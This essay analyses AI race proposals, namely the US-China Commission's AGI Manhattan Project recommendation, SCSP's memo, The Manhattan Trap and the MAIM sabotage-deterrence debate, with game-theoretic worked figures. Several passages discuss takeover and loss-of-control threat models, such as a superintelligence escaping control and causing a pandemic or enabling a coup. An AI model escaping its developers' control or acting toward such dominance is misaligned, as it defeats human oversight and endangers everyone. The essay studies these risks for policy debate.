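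One of the commissioners' two specific requests was for multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for deals with AI, cloud and data centre companies. A company is more willing to build an expensive facility if the government commits to buying from it for several years than if the money depends on each annual budget.

The other request was for a "DX rating", the highest priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. If Nvidia had orders from both Microsoft and the AGI programme, it would have to ship the programme's chips first. Ball noted that the rating would also cover electrical transformers, data services and anything else the programme needed, though it would not let the government seize private property. He thought the commitment could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The commissioners set no budget or deadline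 and did not say who should run the programme.

### One passage and no argument

The report is about 800 pages long. Ball wrote that, as far as he could tell, the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere in it outside this recommendation. The journalist Garrison Lovely also found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all where the commissioners recommended the race to build it. The report's discussion of AGI therefore amounts to one passage, which the commissioners printed more than once. The passage consists of the request, the definition and the two specific measures. It cites no witness or study and doesn't describe how AGI would let one country defeat another.

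The commissioners came closest to giving a reason at the start of their technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), where they wrote that a country with a lead in key technologies, particularly those with first-mover advantages, would "tip the balance of power in its favor". But that sentence introduces a chapter on AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. The commissioners reported that China already had a sizable advantage at every stage of battery production, and they did not suggest that this put it on course to dominate the world. A general statement about all four technologies can support little more than the claim that a lead is useful.

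They were more specific about AI, writing that its military uses "may provide a strategic advantage" to either country in an Indo-Pacific conflict. Such an advantage could decide a war over Taiwan and still leave both sides able to destroy each other's cities.

The commissioners' evidence concerned existing types of military AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had examined almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, and judged that 119 were directly related to AI. Of these, 38 per cent were for autonomous vehicles and 17 per cent for intelligence and surveillance systems. The commissioners warned that this was a limited and dated sample. It shows that China wants AI in its armed forces, but not what a much more general system would add.

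The commissioners also described how a lead in technology can sustain itself. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's chips with the company's CUDA tools. As Nvidia sells more chips, more programmers learn CUDA, which makes it harder for them to switch to another company's chips. But the same chapter includes a counterexample, Huawei. In 2019 the United States cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Google's Android operating system. Huawei built a replacement, and five years later it was running on more than 900 million devices. The protected Chinese market and state support helped Huawei, and a Chinese AGI project would probably have both.

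### What the Commission heard

The chapter drew on a hearing held on 1 February 2024, the transcript of which was published as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Nine witnesses spoke on three panels, which covered the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States, the military uses of AI and quantum technology, and commercial applications of new technologies. No panel was devoted to AGI, and none of the Commission's other five hearings that year was about AI.

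Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the commissioners that there was little public evidence of China fielding military AI systems on a large scale. He said China might fall short of its plans for reasons including corruption, a shortage of trained staff and the Communist Party's need for tight control. These obstacles to turning AI capability into military power would remain even if China had a much better AI model.

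Stokes named four military risks that would arise if China overcame these obstacles. One was that AI might provide new ways to track or attack nuclear forces. In their chapter, the commissioners similarly reported that Chinese military experts had recognised that AI could help track an opponent's submarines and land-based nuclear weapons. But the commissioners did not argue that AGI would make tracking good enough for a disarming strike.

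The chapter's evidence about the American lead doesn't clearly support a crash programme. The commissioners found the United States ahead in most of the things AI depends on. They cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders put the gap in AI models at a year or more, and Alibaba's chairman put it at two or more. Some analysts, however, thought the best Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on some measures by June 2024.

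The commissioners also described how the United States was losing its lead. Chinese companies built on AI models that American firms had published, and the voice-recognition company iFlytek, which Washington had blacklisted, was renting access to Nvidia chips it could not legally buy. An AGI programme would have to prevent this kind of access to keep any lead it gained. The commissioners asked for better enforcement of export controls elsewhere in the report, but their AGI recommendation contains no measures to prevent theft of the finished system.

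### Helberg and Kuiken on coming first

Two commissioners publicly gave reasons that were not in the report. Helberg told Reuters that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" could often cause "shifts in the global balance of power", according to Tong.

Helberg's statement is a modest claim about history. Britain's early industrialisation, for example, shifted the balance of power, but France and Russia remained great powers. The statement therefore supports the view that a lead in AI is useful and might bring military superiority, but not the view that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Helberg also spoke of the first country to *exploit* a technology, which need not be the country that invents it. A government that took this seriously might spend its money on getting companies and armed forces to use AI rather than on reaching AGI first.

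Helberg had made a fuller argument when he opened the February hearing. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If its workers became as productive as American workers, its economy would be about four times as large and it might be able to afford a military four times as large. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that American policy should aim for "technology dominance". He wanted the United States to be able to win great-power wars "beyond any reasonable doubt", so that nobody would start one.

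The arithmetic is correct, since a country with a quarter of its rival's population needs four times the output per person to match its total output. This is an argument for a large and lasting lead in productivity across the whole economy. An AI breakthrough might help provide one, but only if American businesses used it widely and Chinese businesses could not. Helberg's aim of winning any great-power war implies military superiority, and he did not discuss what a nuclear-armed loser might do.

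Kuiken went further at the hearing where the Commission released its report. He said that if China reached AGI first, the United States would find itself at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage", The Washington Times reported. "Perpetual" implies that the loser could never catch up, which is part of what a decisive strategic advantage requires. He did not explain why the gap would be permanent, and his statement addresses the lead but not disarmament.

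### Whether China was racing

Helberg also told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter has plenty of evidence that China wanted to lead in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government adopted a plan to become a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2023 it set a target of raising the country's total computing power by about half within two years. In 2024 it announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy.

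A country could do all this without trying to build an AI that surpassed the best human minds. Some of the commissioners' evidence even suggests that China was not in an all-out race to build one. Chinese regulators required companies to use between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether their models gave "safe" answers. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government in an all-out race would have good reason to lighten that burden.

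Lovely concluded that the report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim. He pointed out that the 2017 plan set a target of a one-trillion-yuan AI industry in 2030, which looked to him like ordinary industrial growth. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing, and a seven-year-old plan is weak evidence of what China's leaders privately intended in 2024. But the commissioners were asking for a wartime effort, so it was up to them to show that China was racing. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

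Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up, but later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the Americans had dozens. A mistaken belief in a secret AGI project could last longer, because such a project would be harder to rule out than missiles, which satellites could eventually count.

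He also found technical errors in the chapter. The commissioners referred to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company, and wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which makes little sense. These errors do not directly affect the strategic argument, but they suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter, which is a reason for caution about its most ambitious proposal.

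### Ball's questions and the commissioners' answers

Ball challenged the premise more directly, asking how anyone could be sure that large general-purpose models would be the source of a decisive military advantage. The commissioners had written about autonomous drones and target-recognition systems, and he doubted that such weapons would depend on very large general models.

He also questioned the comparison with the atomic bomb. AGI might be more like electricity or computers, which armed forces need for almost everything they do but which are not themselves weapons. A Manhattan Project for electricity would have been a strange idea. Someone who agreed with Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that automated researchers, unlike electricity, might design new weapons, but the commissioners did not make this argument.

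Ball doubted that the United States would win a race between governments. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months, perhaps near the Three Gorges Dam, and fill it with a million Nvidia chips. China had not yet concentrated its resources in this way, but an American crash programme might persuade it to start.

He also asked whether the government would merge the leading AI companies, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether their many foreign employees could stay. He wondered whether AGI would need data centres costing $100 billion, since he expected the next generation of larger models to disappoint. METR measured rapid progress over the following year, which makes this last doubt less persuasive but does not show what the government would add to what companies were already building.

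Kuiken and Schriver answered some objections of this sort in an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (February 2025). Asked how the project would work, Kuiken said it would have to use contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had with industry. The Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

Axios also asked whether people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks that "we're gonna have to confront", but did not say whether any government could control AGI. Schriver said he worried less about a lack of regulation than about American complacency while China "surged ahead".

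A few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came unexpectedly close to the best American ones, Kuiken said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He had also told them not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought.

This helps explain why the report offers no evidence that China is racing. Kuiken thought the United States should act without such evidence. That is reasonable when acting needlessly would do little harm, but announcing a Manhattan Project could do a lot of harm, because it might prompt a Chinese government that was not racing to start.

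### Where the idea came from

Ball thought the recommendation read like an insertion, because its wording did not match the rest of the report. He tentatively guessed that some of the authors had added it to test the public's reaction. Kuiken's account is consistent with an insertion, since he told Axios that he had put the idea to the other commissioners himself. He is not among the seven commissioners listed in the transcript of the February 2024 hearing, so the proposal probably did not originate in that hearing. Nothing in his account shows that he meant to test the public's reaction.

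Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, between the hearing and the report. He also predicted a government AGI project, compared it to the Manhattan Project and presented it as a race with China. These similarities could suggest that the commissioners took the idea from him.

No document establishes that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner. The recommendation doesn't cite him, and Kuiken did not mention him in the Axios interview. Ball brought up *Situational Awareness* only as a similar argument. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner brought it to a wide audience. His wide audience makes it more likely that the commissioners had come across his version, but the earlier discussion means they could have heard the idea from someone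 else. Tong noted that OpenAI had called for more government funding of AI only a week before the report came out.

The AGI recommendation also contains nothing like Aschenbrenner's plans for security and control. It does not make his case for a decisive military advantage, though the commissioners may have relied on it. His influence is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the timing and the resemblance between the two proposals.

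### The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo

In January 2025 the incoming administration received a better-developed proposal from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* also invoked the Manhattan Project, but it called for several "moonshot" programmes at once. SCSP reasoned that AGI doesn't depend on hardware alone, so the country could try more than one approach.

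The memo includes much of the practical detail that Ball had found missing. SCSP wanted a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge and the president's AI adviser overseeing the work. A steering committee, like the committee of scientists that promoted radar and the atomic bomb from 1940, would spend six months choosing projects. A national infrastructure bank would lend money for data centres and power.

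SCSP also cited two Chinese research institutes that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. This supports Helberg's claim better than anything in the Commission's chapter on AI. But the institutes' goal does not show that China has a national crash programme, and several American companies had the same goal. SCSP added that China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States, while US private investment in AI was almost nine times higher than China's.

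SCSP's main reason for wanting to win was economic. It described AGI as the next general-purpose technology after mechanisation, electrification and digital computing, and noted that the United States had led all three earlier waves. But those leads did not let the country dominate every rival, so the precedents support only the claim that a lead is useful. SCSP nevertheless concluded that its plan could "secure dominance for the next century", and gave no further reason to expect a lead in AGI to achieve so much more. SCSP also argued that running several AGI programmes at once is affordable, in which case China can probably afford one too.

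SCSP's memo also called for the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned against the United States. It listed cyberattack systems and biological weapons platforms as possible targets. China could prepare the same options against an American cluster, especially one on a military base.

The table compares the support that the Commission and SCSP gave to each of the six links.

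| Link | The Commission and its members | SCSP |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | None | Asserted: the next level of AGI would arrive in 2025 |
| Lead | Asserted: the country that came second would stay behind | Asserted: early action would secure a century of dominance |
| Conversion | Evidence about existing military AI only | Plans for a military cluster, but no account of the weapons it would produce |
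| Disarmament | Remarks on tracking nuclear forces, with no connection to AGI | None |
| Non-interference | None | Calls for better security against theft and sabotage |
| Control | Kuiken acknowledged risks and preferred American ownership | A call to settle the roles of government and companies, with nothing on AI escaping control |

### What became of the recommendation

Congress did not act quickly on the proposal. In February 2025 Axios reported that commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. Congress was busy with reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget legislation, though Axios expected work on specific bills to pick up. There is no sign that Congress has since funded the kind of AGI project the Commission wanted, although the executive branch has started its own AI programmes.

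The Commission moved on to other subjects for its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). It heard 50 witnesses at six hearings, on topics including Chinese manufacturing, energy and space, but none of the hearings was about AGI. When the report appeared that November, the technology proposal that drew attention was for a national quantum programme, which Breaking Defense covered in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). This change of emphasis doesn't mean the commissioners had withdrawn their earlier recommendation. They usually publish in November, so their 2026 report had not appeared by early October 2026.

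The commission returned to the rewards of coming first in its 2025 report, writing that whichever country led in quantum technology and AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy" and make breakthroughs in energy and medicine. A country that could read its rivals' secrets would have a great advantage in intelligence and cyberwarfare, but it would still have to find their submarines to disarm those rivals.

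## Superintelligence Strategy and the papers that turn the premise against a race, 2024 to 2025

The Commission did not discuss what China might do while the United States built AGI. In December 2024, a month after the Commission's report, Katzke and Futerman focused on that question in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accepted what advocates of a race believe the winner would gain, and argued that anyone who believes it should not race. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any attempt to win. Both arguments depend on the idea of a decisive advantage.

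### The racers' own assumption

Katzke and Futerman say that the case for racing depends on the first state to build superintelligence gaining a decisive military advantage. This would require a rapid leap in military capability, large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The case also requires that states put their own survival first, as the theory of international relations called defensive realism holds, and that they understand what superintelligence could do.

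Katzke and Futerman write that they "assume (but do not argue for)" these conditions. Their paper is an internal critique, which starts from an opponent's premises and shows that they lead to a different conclusion, so it is not evidence that the premise is true. Their footnote for the claim that superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear retaliation leads back to Aschenbrenner, so counting both works as support would count one argument twice.

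The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war. If China's leaders believe that an American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they have reason to attack the project before it is finished, even at some risk of retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this. Its rivals might not know what superintelligence could do, but the case for racing assumes that they know and are racing themselves. The United States might keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres, electricity supply and many researchers it would need would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

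Theft creates a similar problem. If China can steal the project's work, the United States gains no lead. Security good enough to prevent theft would leave force as China's only way to stop the United States from pulling ahead. It would also concentrate the work in a few places, where an attack would do more damage.

These alternatives leave out the possibility that China's leaders understand the danger too late, or understand it in time but decide that attacking a nuclear power would be worse. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly fought the leading state. But players in a game risk nothing, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a government would do.

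They describe loss of control of a superintelligence as the second danger and take no position on how likely it is. They argue that this danger is worse if the racers' premise is true, because a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. A race also gives governments a reason to move researchers from work on control to work on capability.

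The third danger is domestic. Whoever commanded such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies, making a coup much easier. This danger depends less on the premise than the danger of war does. A coup doesn't require finding enemy submarines, so an AI that gave its owner only military superiority could still threaten a democracy from within.

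### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

The table compares the two games. The trust dilemma uses their payoffs, and the prisoner's dilemma changes one of them for illustration.

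| Outcome | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| One state races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both states race | 1 each | 1 each |

The paper's printed payoffs for a lone racer are reversed under the usual convention, which lists the row player's payoff first. The figures here follow the paper's description of the game.

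Let *q* be the probability that the other state holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so holding back is better if *q* is above one-ninth, about 11 per cent. If racing while the other state holds back were worth 9 instead of 2, *q* would have to be above 50 per cent. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the value of *q*. Katzke and Futerman use a threshold of this kind to argue that inspections need not be perfect, because a state can accept some risk that the other is cheating when mutual restraint is much better than a race.

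The disagreement is thus about the value of racing alone. Suppose a victory in which the winner keeps control of its AI and its own institutions is worth 20, and every other result is worth nothing. A state with a one-in-ten chance of such a victory would value racing alone at 2, and one with a six-in-ten chance at 12. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve the control problem and a well-protected project can survive, so he could agree with Katzke and Futerman about the value of such a victory and still conclude that the United States was in a prisoner's dilemma.

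Under defensive realism, the payoff from winning is also low, because a state that wants only to survive gains little from dominating the world if its rivals are already holding back. One that wanted to remake the world would value victory more, and might race even against a rival it trusted.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how the choice depends on what the other side is likely to do. In their example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if the government cared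 only about its own survival.

Such agreements are rare. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal secrets that would be useful in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence would be easier to check than a ban on military AI, because rivals can already observe the largest data centres from outside, and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. They acknowledge that checking would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power. Checking may already be hard, since a company might use the same building to serve customers and to train its next model.

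### What Superintelligence Strategy adds to the premise

Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Wang was running the AI training-data supplier Scale AI at the time. Schmidt's involvement was more surprising, because two months earlier SCSP, the think tank he founded, had asked the incoming administration for a large AGI cluster on a military base.

*Superintelligence Strategy* adds electromagnetic weapons, which disable electronics, to the drones and cyberweapons that might produce subnuclear dominance. To gain a strategic monopoly, a state would also have to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.

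Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, who had no way to strike back at Spain. They name weapons that might overturn the nuclear balance, but they don't show that any would work against an opponent who had time to prepare.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Wildeford and Delaney gave three reasons to doubt that superintelligence would lead to world domination. AI capability may not jump suddenly, in which case China, which they estimated was about six months behind, would stay close. China might also steal the leading model. Finally, nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to keep a second-strike capability, even without the best AI.

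Hendrycks and Khoja answered the first of these in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that a country that fully automated its AI research might leap so far ahead that a gap of a few months no longer mattered. They call this process an intelligence recursion, and it is the same idea as Bostrom's crossover. They also put less weight on particular weapons than on the ability to develop and field new ones faster than anyone else.

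They quoted two chief executives as evidence. Amodei had written that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help to build better AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had imagined doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Both men were writing about the pace of research, so their statements bear on the speed and lead links but not on submarines, mobile launchers or missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja did not answer the point about protected arsenals, and said only that a state with sole possession of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence". *Superintelligence Strategy* and its defence list mechanisms for disarmament but add little to Aschenbrenner's case that AI could disarm a rival.

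Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with the Commission about what follows from the premise. They objected that a Manhattan Project for AGI relies on the assumption that other countries would accept permanent inferiority or the risk of human extinction. They expected such a project to provoke countermeasures and make the United States less secure.

### How the threat of sabotage is supposed to work

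Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence and fears soon being at the rival's mercy. The rival may promise to use its AI peacefully, but nobody could enforce that promise once the rival had superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.

The threatened state therefore warns that it will disable the project. It can make this threat because the most advanced AI depends on large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide or protect. The rival expects that continuing would lose it its investment and perhaps start a war, so it gives up its attempt at dominance. Because each side can threaten the other in this way, neither makes an all-out bid for dominance.

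Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible responses as a ladder of escalation. A state would start by spying, then move to covert interference, open interference, physical force and finally wider hostilities. They want governments to explain in advance what would make them escalate, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it has happened. Waiting for proof of a decisive advantage would be too late, because by then the state may have no way to respond.

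Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper does not make clear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is both, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave roughly like this anyway and recommend agreements and communication to make the result more stable. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the advice, for instance by urging the United States to protect its data centres so well that the threat fails.

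### How much a rival has to believe

MAIM requires rivals to think that superintelligence might give someone a decisive advantage, but it does not require them to be right. For example, an American superintelligence might find every Chinese missile submarine, or it might miss half of them. If Chinese intelligence cannot tell which would happen, China's leaders will make the same decision in either case.

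Let *p* be the probability, in a rival's judgement, that it will be dominated unless it acts. Let *L* be its loss if that happens and *C* the cost of acting. If acting is sure to work, the rival should act when

*p × L > C*

If the loss is 100 and the harm from acting is 10, the threshold for acting is a 10 per cent chance of the loss. A Chinese government that thought its deterrent had a 90 per cent chance of surviving would be at that threshold.

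But sabotage may fail, and *C* depends on how the other side responds. If sabotage works with probability *s*, the threshold becomes *C* / (*s × L*). The table applies this formula to three rungs of the ladder, using invented figures and a loss *L* of 100. For physical force, *C* represents a 30 per cent chance of a war as bad as domination. The last column gives the level of belief above which each rung is a better choice than those below it.

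| Response | Cost | Chance of success | Belief needed to beat doing nothing | Belief needed to be the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 2 | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| Open interference | 10 | 50% | 20% | 32% |
| Physical force | 30 | 90% | 33% | 50% |

A modest suspicion is enough to justify covert interference, but a government would need to be fairly sure that it faced domination before it risked a war. This difference helps settle a dispute over whether Chinese leaders would act. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that they would ever be confident enough, because the future effects of AI are so uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt them even when the stakes are low. Both can be right, because the agencies' routine work makes spying and covert interference likely but is little evidence of whether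 a government would attack targets in the United States, a nuclear power.

Because of this threshold, the premise can also support sabotage without supporting a race. If an American project had a one-in-ten chance of producing dominance, China might have reason to interfere with it, but even without interference the project would fail to produce dominance nine times in ten.

In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that accompanied the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues asked American readers to imagine that China was ahead and close to AI that could improve itself. They expected that the United States would treat this as a national security emergency. The exercise is effective because few Americans would wait to act until they had proof that their submarines were vulnerable.

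### Loss of control as a separate reason to act

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a second reason for sabotage, which is that a rival might lose control of its superintelligence, and it could then threaten everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies would have reason to worry about a country that let AI systems design their successors with little supervision.

This argument does not require any state to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Even if every nuclear deterrent were perfectly secure and no government could turn superintelligence into dominance, China could still suffer if an American system escaped and caused a pandemic. The AI would need only what Sotala called a major strategic advantage, the ability to cause a catastrophe.

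The fear of losing control also affects both countries in the same way. If American leaders share it, they have a reason to slow down even without Chinese pressure, and they can do so without appearing to surrender. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, notes that the United States might present a slowdown as a response to its own safety concerns.

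But a government will act on the danger of losing control only if it believes in it, and beliefs vary a great deal. Leaders who expect engineers to solve the problem may still fear domination. For them the loss-of-control argument adds nothing, and MAIM again depends on the original premise of decisive strategic advantage.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The first detailed criticism came within days from three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a state might race even if it believed a rival's threat to sabotage its programme. Giving in would mean losing the programme anyway, and sabotage would leave the state little worse off, so it may as well try.

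Suppose, for example, that success is worth 100 and that rivals have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project. Racing is then worth 10 on average, while giving up is worth nothing. To deter the racer, sabotage would have to impose a loss of more than 11 beyond the loss of the project itself. Covert interference is unlikely to do that. Measures higher on the escalation ladder might, but they are also the ones that risk war.

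David Abecassis made a similar point about cost in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM can be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to protect its data centres with money it could otherwise spend on research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, might steer it towards safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, it would reveal its intentions, making it easier for others to justify stronger measures.

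These effects are plausible, but they amount to delay and information. Deterrence in the full sense requires the racer to prefer stopping, which depends on what it gets in return. If its rivals also stop and let it verify that they have, giving up might be worth far more than nothing. The racer would then stop partly because of threats and partly because of a verified agreement.

One early critic treated superintelligence as a prize of potentially infinite value. If so, no finite punishment could deter a state from taking even a small chance of winning it. Racing would always beat restraint, and sabotaging a rival would look better than cooperating with it.

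Assigning the prize infinite value makes the conclusion too easy to reach. A country that develops AI slowly might also win the prize eventually, so its prospects would be infinite too, and the calculation would give neither country a reason to hurry. The critic also allowed that the other country might benefit greatly. If so, coming second would be tolerable, and fear would no longer be a reason to race. Even so, the larger a state believes the prize to be, the harder it is to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address the infinite case. They say they do not believe any state would seek dominance at all costs if it expected a strong enough response, but they give no further argument.

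### Whether a state would dare to carry it out

A threat is also useless if nobody believes the state will carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might judge the risk of nuclear war worse than the risk of American domination.

Hendrycks and Khoja used almost the same fact to defend MAIM. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the limit, which suggests that vague threats can deter. But if the same threat keeps China from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep China from attacking American data centres. The example supports ambiguous threats in general, but here it helps those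 who want to race.

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points and found it weaker or more doubtful on all of them. It is easy to see who has launched a nuclear missile, for example, but it may be impossible to prove who interfered with an AI project. They also noted that a nuclear power can be almost sure that it could retaliate after a first strike, whereas sabotage might fail, and its victim could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

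Hendrycks and Khoja rejected the comparison as a test. They said MAIM does not rely on retaliation, so a state does not need forces that survive a first strike. The risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. They compared MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The answer about attribution is good because an investor worries about losing a data centre whoever destroys it. The Iranian example is less helpful because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China would be sabotaging a country with thousands of them. Once MAIM no longer resembles nuclear deterrence, its supporters cannot use the long nuclear peace as evidence that it would be stable.

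Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the attempt to dominate everyone else is the coercive act, and that stopping it is self-defence. This reply relies on the premise of decisive strategic advantage. If superintelligence would bring its owner only faster growth and better conventional weapons, an American project would threaten China no more than an American aircraft factory does. Sabotaging its data centres would then be an attack on a rival's economy, which China could hardly justify as self-defence.

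Today, training AI is a normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a data centre is an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But nuclear norms changed after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the weapons did, whereas MAIM requires states to act before there has been any comparable demonstration of AI.

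### Seeing the danger in time

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it can tell which projects are dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold examined this requirement in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which later also published the reply.

Arnold argued that states would watch the wrong things. Computing power, chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report it, and with research spread across a dozen companies, they have a lot to watch.

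He described two kinds of mistake. The United States might notice China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was building superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until China had won. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely. If each side also suspects that the other is about to attack, each has a reason to attack first.

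The belief threshold makes false alarms especially dangerous. Suppose one in twenty of a rival's large AI projects is a real bid for dominance that would succeed. Suppose also an intelligence agency recognises nine in ten real bids but mistakes one in ten harmless projects for a bid. Out of 100 projects, it will raise on average 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. An alarm is therefore right about 32 per cent of the time, well above the 10 per cent threshold. A government that followed the simple rule would act on every alarm, and about two out of three of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

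Arnold noted that a spy who can see how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably steal its methods too. The laboratory's government therefore has strong reason to keep spies out, and perhaps to spread false information about the laboratory's progress. Openness would make MAIM more stable, but it would also give each side's competitor a chance to catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes war more likely, but argue that the problem comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Their proposals, including inspections and regular talks, are meant to reduce it. This is a persuasive defence of the inspections and talks, but a weaker defence of preparing to attack, because a government with plans ready can act on a false alarm more quickly.

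### Where to draw a red line

Critics also asked what would trigger sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", in which a country takes many small steps, none alarming enough to justify a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at intelligence recursion, which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AI systems were designing the next generation without people. They add that red lines need not be exact, since laws often use words such as "reasonable" and people still obey them.

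People can obey a vague law partly because courts clarify it case by case. No court can do this for the United States and China, which would have to learn where the line is through warnings and small acts of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that early escalation might be needed to communicate the line if talks fail, so clarifying the line this way involves some of the danger it is meant to prevent.

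Full autonomy is also hard to recognise from outside. AI already writes most of the code at some companies, and people may keep approving its work long after they stop making the important decisions. A company could keep a few people in the process and claim that it had not reached full autonomy.

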